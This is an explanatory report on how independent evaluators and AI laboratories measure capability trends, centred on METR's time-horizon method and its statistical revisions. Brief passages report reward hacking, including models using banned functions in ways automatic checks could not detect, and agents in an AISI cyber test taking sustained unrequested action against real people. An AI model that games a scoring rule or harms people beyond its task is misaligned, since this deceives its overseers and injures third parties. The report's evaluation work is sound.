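# Tracking AI capability trends through independent evaluators and laboratory disclosures

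## Who measures AI progress, and what do they publish?

Tracking AI progress means measuring what AI models can do and how that changes from one model to the next. Some of the evidence comes from third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its evidence. The rest comes from the developers themselves, usually called laboratories. Laboratory disclosure is anything they publish about their own models or research. Most tracking focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

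The field is young. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began testing models in November 2023 and released the first public overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The nonprofit METR introduced its best-known measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because, its researchers wrote, it was unclear what existing test scores meant in the real world. That problem still affects much of what evaluators and laboratories publish.

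### How a test works

Nearly every number in the field is based on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A hypothetical benchmark might consist of 20 broken spreadsheets. The easiest has a single mistyped formula, which an accountant would find in two minutes. The hardest is a company budget full of errors that feed into one another, which would take the same accountant two days to fix. The model tries to repair each file, and a program compares the resulting totals with the correct ones. The model's score is the number of files it gets right.

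A language model on its own only produces text. If the tester pastes each spreadsheet into the prompt and asks for corrections, the model might repair 6 of the 20. To open files and check its own work, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and runs it step by step as an agent. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. This repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its budget. With the scaffold, the same model, unchanged, might repair 11 of the files.

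AISI compared agents on SWE-bench, a public benchmark of software repairs. The best scaffolds from outside developers had their largest advantage in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less or the benchmark had few hard tasks left.

Choosing a good scaffold is part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance in a test. Even a simple prompt can affect scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics. The prompt only told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without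 it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

Tuning the test set-up on the same tasks that count towards the score inflates a model's results, so METR keeps a small development set separate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on that set before running the model on the larger test set, six times per task. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate what models can do.

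Suppose that two years later five new models each repair 19 or 20 of the spreadsheets. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and four other models, for example, all five scored between 95% and 100% on three sets of advanced high-school mathematics problems. The same five ranged from about 42% to 80% on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, so the mathematics scores alone would not have shown how much the models differ.

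Evaluators respond by writing harder tests, but struggle to keep up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, describes the organisation's newly enlarged task suite as already "nearly saturated". The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests in its main index in June 2026 and dropped another, partly to better tell frontier models apart.

Between the tasks a model always passes and those it always fails lies a stretch where it sometimes succeeds. Evaluators describe this with a logistic curve, along which the chance of success falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get harder:

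$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model passes the task, $\theta$ is the model's ability and $\delta$ is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. When ability and difficulty are equal, $p$ is one half. It rises to about 88% when difficulty is two units below ability, and falls to about 12% when difficulty is two units above. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, which explains saturation. If every task is far too easy, even a large gain in ability barely changes the score.

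CAISI fits this formula to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, estimating all the abilities and difficulties together. It then scales the scores so that a 400-point increase means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. If a model has even odds of solving a task, a model that scores 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. METR also fits a logistic curve, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Its headline figure, the time horizon, is the task length at which the curve gives a stated chance of success, usually 50%.

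The curve is an average over tasks, so a fitted success rate of 50% does not mean the agent has a 50% chance of success on each one. METR examined the results of an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

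### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free access to their models. Epoch AI, a research group, mainly synthesizes results. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Artificial Analysis also publishes a single score, the Intelligence Index, based on tests it runs itself under standard conditions. The index gives equal weight to four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The company sells subscriptions to AI laboratories and other businesses.

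The other two are government bodies, and their testing tends to focus on national security. AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff. By the end of 2025 it had studied over 30 frontier systems. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people that their task did not call for. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and on 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume.

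CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It had a new name by October 2026, but its assessments from that summer carry the old one. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the new name and the mandate. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover tests both before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AISI also depends on voluntary cooperation, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

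| Evaluator | Type of body | What it tests | Main published indicator | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Agents on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks; risk of losing control | Time horizon | Public models, and some unreleased ones by agreement |
| Epoch AI | Research group | General capability, with separate scales for software engineering and mathematics | ECI | Benchmark scores of released models |
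| Artificial Analysis | Company | Knowledge work, coding, science, general knowledge | Intelligence Index | Mostly released models, through commercial interfaces |
| AISI | UK government directorate | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, effects on society | Success rates by domain, and the length of cyber tasks that models complete | Models before and after release, by voluntary agreement |
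| CAISI | US government centre | General capability, cyber, security and safeguards, in US and foreign models | Capability scale comparing US and Chinese models | The same, plus open-weight models on its own servers |

An open-weight model, in the last row, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### What laboratories publish

Laboratory disclosure takes several forms, written for different readers:

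- Release-day score tables set a new model's benchmark results beside those of its rivals and predecessors.
- A system card is the longer document that a developer publishes with a model, reporting its capability and safety tests. Some developers call it a model card.
- Risk reports argue from such tests, and from evidence inside the company, how much danger its models pose and whether the safeguards are good enough.
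- Posts about internal research give figures that nobody outside could collect, such as how much of a company's own code its models write.
- Securities filings are the documents a company must publish when it sells shares to the public. They are for investors, and misleading statements in them carry legal liability.

In all of these, the developer chooses much of what to report. For example, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it announced that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the US company Anthropic. CAISI later reran two of Z.ai's benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics, and reproduced the published scores. Its other results gave less support to the comparison with Anthropic's models. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the earlier Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which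 CAISI wrote and keeps private. On a public benchmark of software repairs, it scored about 75%, compared with 87% for Opus 4.8.

A laboratory can report accurate scores and still use them to rank its model too highly. Z.ai also published no benchmark results on cyberattack skills, resistance to hijacking or how well the model refuses dangerous requests, the subjects that take up most of CAISI's assessment.

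### Level, rate, usefulness and danger

People often use a single test result to judge how good a model is now, how fast models are improving, how useful they are in practice, and how dangerous they are, even though one of these can be high while another is low.

Level and rate are the easiest pair to separate. In AISI's cyber tests, models had reached the level where they could complete, half the time, tasks that would take an expert over an hour by mid-2025, and the length of those tasks was doubling roughly every eight months. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, it found similar rates of growth at very different levels, so a model can be bad at something and still be improving at it very quickly. In notes on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen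 than on software tasks.

A model's usefulness depends on things that benchmarks leave out by design. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people, partly stated goals and knowledge of recent events. METR therefore compares a model that can complete eight-hour tasks to someone without context, such as a new hire or freelancer, and says that such a model could not automate all jobs.

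Evaluators can measure AI's usefulness directly by giving it to some people and not others, then comparing how they do. They call the difference uplift. In one AISI study, people without expertise tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Such studies are slow and hard to run, and the methods are not settled. In November 2026, the US government was still asking for comments on a first draft of guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence.

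Test scores are only indirect evidence of how dangerous a model is. In the summer of 2026, the British and American institutes (UK AISI and CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten and got to step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a complete success would show only that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems.

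On capability alone, Kimi K3 is less worrying than the US models. But the institutes tested the US models with some safeguards switched off, and the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot planned to release its weights, which would let anyone hosting a copy get around whatever safeguards it has. Kimi K3 may well be more useful to an attacker without special access, even though it is less capable. METR has only recently begun to study the separate question of what models tend to do when nobody directs them to cause harm.

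### Who relies on the figures

Developers use the indicators to choose which AI model to build on, and Artificial Analysis describes its index as a metric for them. They care about how useful a model is and have to infer that from its capability level. Forecasters care about how fast capabilities improve. METR's *Why donate?* calls the time-horizon research "central to forecasts" of when AI will have transformative effects, whereas AISI warns readers not to treat its trends report as a forecast.

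Laboratories also use capability measurements. Many have adopted safety policies, following an approach that METR helped develop, that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. A test that understates a model's ability can therefore delay those safeguards.

Governments use the results most widely. In Britain, AISI's findings inform policy, go to national security partners and help companies decide how to deploy their models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In the United States, CAISI also monitors foreign models and the state of international competition. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. The White House settled that framework in August 2026 but had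 not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the government tests for or how it uses the results.

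## How does METR's time horizon measure a model's ability?

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. This measure lets METR put very different models on one chart, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), with a horizon of two seconds, to models from late 2026, with horizons of about a working week.

### Choosing and timing the tasks

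The method needs tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the original suite of 170, which came from three collections:

- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step questions that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is a shell script.
- HCAST supplied 97 tasks of between one minute and 30 hours. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute one, it writes a script that converts data from one format to another.
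- RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems, each meant to take an expert eight hours.

A program scores each task. METR wants every task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

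METR then pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. For the 2025 paper, METR used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If three people finish in one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8, or two hours, whereas the ordinary mean is 3 hours 20 minutes. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and because it predicts the models' success better than the ordinary mean.

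METR bases a task's length only on people's successful attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR leaves out the failures because many had little to do with how hard the task was. Some people lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme encouraged others to guess quickly or give up. But the people who finish a hard task may be unusually fast, so its measured length is probably too short. METR expects this to affect the longest tasks most, which would make it underestimate the models' abilities.

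METR also calculated a time horizon for its own contractors, counting their failures as it does for models. The result was about 1.5 hours, although the contractors could spend up to eight hours on a task. METR considers this figure artificially low, but it shows that having a two-hour horizon is not the same as matching a person who has two hours to work.

Some tasks have no measured time. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves. The RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours, because people had eight hours to score as high as they could. An agent passes a RE-Bench task if it reaches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

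### Running the agent

METR runs the agent six times on each task (about eight in the 2025 paper) and records each run as a pass or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

Staff then check whether the agent was allowed to read and write enough text. They also look for reward hacking, which means passing by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

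Automatic checks would not catch every violation of a task's rules. One RE-Bench task bans certain programming functions, and the 2025 paper reports that models sometimes used them indirectly, in ways that no program could detect. This had little effect on the results at the time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, including manual review and the inevitable repairs to broken tasks.

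### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR's logistic curve for each model has this form:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the human time in minutes, $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from the model's results. For a given $b$, a higher $a$ means a more capable model. The logit falls by $b$ each time the task length doubles, so a large $b$ means the chance of success drops sharply as tasks get longer.

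METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, such as crosswords of different sizes. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts three times as much in total as a family of one.

At a 50% chance of success the odds are even and the logit is zero, which gives the 50% horizon. At 80% the odds are four to one and the logit is $\ln 4$, or about 1.386. Solving for $t$ in each case gives:

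$$t_{50} = 2^{a/b} \qquad\qquad t_{80} = t_{50} \cdot 2^{-1.386/b}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and $b = 0.6$. Then $a$ is $0.6 \times \log_2 120$, or about 4.14. The 80% horizon is $1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31$ halvings below 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes. On the same curve, the model has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

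GPT-5 is close to this case. On LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) summarised METR's original results for the model as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.56. Across the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

Anyone handing work to a model without checking it would want a much higher success rate. In the worked example, the 99% horizon would be only about 36 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

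The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon by resampling its data 10,000 times, choosing task families, tasks and runs at random, and refitting the curve each time. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The intervals are wide, but the errors tend to shift all models' horizons in the same direction. If the suite's two-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the growth from one model to the next will change much less. METR is therefore more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,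 2026), a reanalysis, reaches the same conclusion.

### The trend and its revisions

METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time. If the doubling time is $m$ months, the horizon grows by a factor of $2^{12/m}$ in a year.

METR found in its 2025 paper that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). This is about seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. The 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days. By extending the trend since 2019, METR estimated that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029 (central estimate). The steeper trend of 2024 and early 2025 would move that date to about 2027, but it was based on only seven models.

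In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53 others, often because the description was confusing or the task was easy to reward-hack. On the new suite, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold growth a year.

About half of the apparent acceleration, from a doubling time of seven months to 4.3, comes from starting the trend line in 2023 instead of 2019. On the old task suite, with models up to late 2025, the doubling time was 196 days counting from 2019 and 165 days counting from 2023. The rest of the drop, from 165 days to 131, came mainly from the changed tasks. The measured horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

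The latest version came out on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented results from a new suite, TH2. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

In two years, a two-hour horizon would grow to about 22 hours at the first of these rates, 95 at the second and 200 at the third. When METR fitted the Time Horizon 1.1 results using only models released since 2024, the doubling time was already 89 days, or 2.9 months, so the newest figure alone is not evidence that progress sped up during 2026.

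### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. By January 2026, it had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. Its new task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which helped for a while. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one.

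It is hard to time people on long tasks, though, because a single attempt at a 16-hour task takes a professional two working days and may well fail. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is close to the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the high end is more than eight working days. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, although she works at METR. She attributed the wide interval to the task suite being nearly saturated.

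The formula shows why the range is so wide. With $b = 0.6$, a model that passes 60% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 13 hours, and one that passes 80% has a horizon of about 40 hours. If all 31 long tasks were exactly eight hours long, the second model would pass only about six more than the first. One or two faulty tasks, or a few wrong estimates of human time, could therefore move the result by many hours.

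In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon, METR's best-known indicator, could therefore no longer rank the strongest models. Other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no published horizon that summer. METR generally attributes such gaps to limited staff capacity, and cautions that the chart is not a complete record of the most capable models.

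METR also tested models in other ways. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) evaluated it for the company on five tasks chosen to show whether the model could speed up AI research. One task was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

TH2 can measure longer time horizons than the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as more open-ended than the original ones and estimated to take people far longer. According to Faisal, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks in the new suite that take a person about a working week.

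The table lists that result with earlier ones. The GPT-2 figure comes from the 2025 paper, the Claude Opus 4.6 figure from Cotra, and the others from METR's release of Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | Year of release | Task suite | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Original | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
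| o3 | 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | TH2 | about a working week | |

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above roughly 40. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about one working week, or 40 hours, is near the top of that range, though it was measured on a different suite. Two more doublings would bring the horizon to a working month. At the TH2 rate, that would take a little over seven months and happen in 2027, about two years before the central estimate in the 2025 paper.

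The week-long figure is probably less reliable than the two-hour horizons of 2025. It depends on tasks that few people have time to attempt, so METR has to rely more on estimates of how long those tasks would take. The full title of the November update says the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

### Common misreadings

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task a model can do, using a person's time as the unit. It is easily mistaken for the time an agent can work on its own. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and look up less. A model with a two-hour horizon might need 20 minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. It could also run for a whole day on a harder task and still fail.

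METR's task times come from newcomers to the task, which is a problem for people who read the horizon as a share of jobs. The 2025 paper compares outside contractors with the staff who maintain METR's own code, using real problems from that code. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Overall, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take an experienced employee only about 7 to 24 minutes. The ratio is rough because METR tested only a handful of problems, but the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

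The horizon covers only work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a week in software could have a horizon of minutes in another job. Even within those three fields, the figure is an average. AISI publishes a separate measure for cyber tasks, and Newsroom America reports that models still did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, one of the tests in METR's November update.

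## How firm is the time-horizon trend?

The doubling time of the trend on METR's chart is much firmer than the horizon of any particular model. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, wrote in a METR note of January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon might as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. METR's estimate at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa saw little sense in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, and considered the slope of the long-run trend the paper's most important result.

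The slope is firmer because METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon $h$. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor $c$ only adds a constant:

$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

If every published horizon is off by the same factor $c$, the whole line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. The date at which horizons reach a given length shifts by $m \log_2 c$ months, where $m$ is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, each milestone would arrive 4.3 months later than the chart shows if all published horizons were double their true length, and about 14 months later if they were ten times their true length.

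An error changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks along the line. On the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, the first GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 5.3 hours, a difference of 6.5 doublings. If METR had overstated the length of five-hour tasks by a factor of two relative to four-minute ones, one of those doublings would be spurious, and the true doubling time would be about 155 days instead of 131.

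The same error matters more over a shorter part of the trend. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, both from 2025, the horizon grew from 2.0 to 5.3 hours. If METR had overstated the length of five-hour tasks twofold relative to two-hour ones, the real growth would be only a factor of 1.3. Kwa argues in the note that even an error that depends on task length would barely affect the long-run doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. The note also cites Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham, who had pointed out that most of the longer tasks had no measured times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

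### Errors in the human times

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR could not get valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Tasks of eight hours or more determine the newest models' horizons, and in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 26 of the 31 such tasks relied on estimates.

In a March 2026 METR note, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, measured how noisy people's task times and estimates of those times are. He compared different people's times on the same task, and compared estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. Averaging three successful attempts reduces the factor of three to about 1.8.

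Noise of this kind probably makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose length METR overstated. Barry tried two corrections. The first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. The second added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

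The backward extrapolation made no substantial difference to models before Opus 4.5, so this error does change the trend's slope, but only slightly. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% removes about two-thirds of a doubling, out of nearly eight doublings since the first GPT-4.

In the LessWrong reanalysis of November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the whole trend. METR's method treats each task's length as exactly known. ErnestScribbler let the lengths vary, to reflect how few people had timed each task and how many lengths were only estimates, and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts, which METR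 leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these tests.

Correcting for noise in the long tasks would shorten the estimated horizons, while counting failed attempts would lengthen them. Kwa also noted that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than METR's contractors, so measuring against them would shorten every horizon. There is no obvious way to combine these corrections into a better estimate for any one model.

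### The March 2026 correction

The choice of statistical method matters too, as METR learned from its own mistake. METR's code fits a model's success curve by finding the slope and horizon that make the observed passes and failures most likely, but it also included a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often use such penalties to keep a fit from following noise too closely. Here, the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow.

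A strong model such as Opus 4.6 usually passes most of the tasks in the suite. A shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. For a weak model, which fails most of the suite, the estimate is too short.

On 3 March 2026 METR reduced the penalty to almost zero. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6 dropping from at most about 15 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizons rose because they had generally been too short. The mistake had also made the trend slightly too steep, because it made the shortest 50% horizons too short and the longest too long. However, a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling and lies well inside Opus 4.6's confidence interval.

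Barry then refitted the data with eleven alternative methods to look for other choices that might matter as much. For Opus 4.6, the horizon estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. Estimates for other models differed less, because the suite has more tasks on both sides of their horizons.

Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The standard logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so fitting them flattens the whole curve. In one experiment in the note, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. This was strictly better than its real performance, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

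| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The drop on unpublished tasks could suggest that the model had seen the public ones in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The drop came almost entirely from the machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench, all of which are public. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these problems, where Opus 4.5 never had. Barry suspects this only shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate, and considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of method. METR's published intervals already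 include the uncertainty from task choice.

The 80% horizon is less reliable. Moss (2026) argued in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR overstated it roughly tenfold. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and at 80% success the unusually hard ones lower the average success rate more than the unusually easy ones raise it. Accounting for this, Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15.

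Kwa and Barry replied in the comments that METR's curve already reflects this variation, since METR fits it to all the tasks of each length, easy and hard. Moss admitted describing METR's method wrongly, but did not accept that it captures the effect properly. Barry's statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice as *long* as METR's, and Barry suggested that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Specialists using much the same data therefore disagree about the 80% horizon by more than a factor of ten, although Moss found that the choice of model changed forecasts by only about a year or two.

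### Equal multiples are not equal gains

A logarithmic chart makes a rise from 3 minutes to 30 look as large as one from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two rises are comparable. Instead of assuming how difficulty increases with the time a task takes humans, they estimated it from METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it, as examiners do with test questions.

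Difficulty rose roughly steadily with task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. The first of those two tenfold jumps is therefore much easier than the second. A model whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 is only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any given length.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that the new curve was not just following noise by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. It did better than the best version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures they used. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For some of those models, the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

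They also found that repeated runs carry less information than METR's method implies, so six runs on one task are a poor substitute for six different tasks. If runs were independent, a model would get the same result on every run of a task about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%.

None of this overturns the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also computed an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart may record growing ability well even where the label "minutes" is misleading. It is harder to tell whether equal steps on the chart represent equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by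 how much. If so, the question of whether progress is accelerating has no clear answer without a scale proportional to capability.

The problem could return as tasks get longer. METR's older suite has no tasks over 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate beyond that point. If the rise in difficulty flattens again, a modest improvement in models could lengthen horizons sharply.

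### Steady exponential growth, or something faster?

A single doubling time describes the trend only if growth is exponential. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is superexponential, and forecasts based on a fixed doubling time will underestimate future time horizons.

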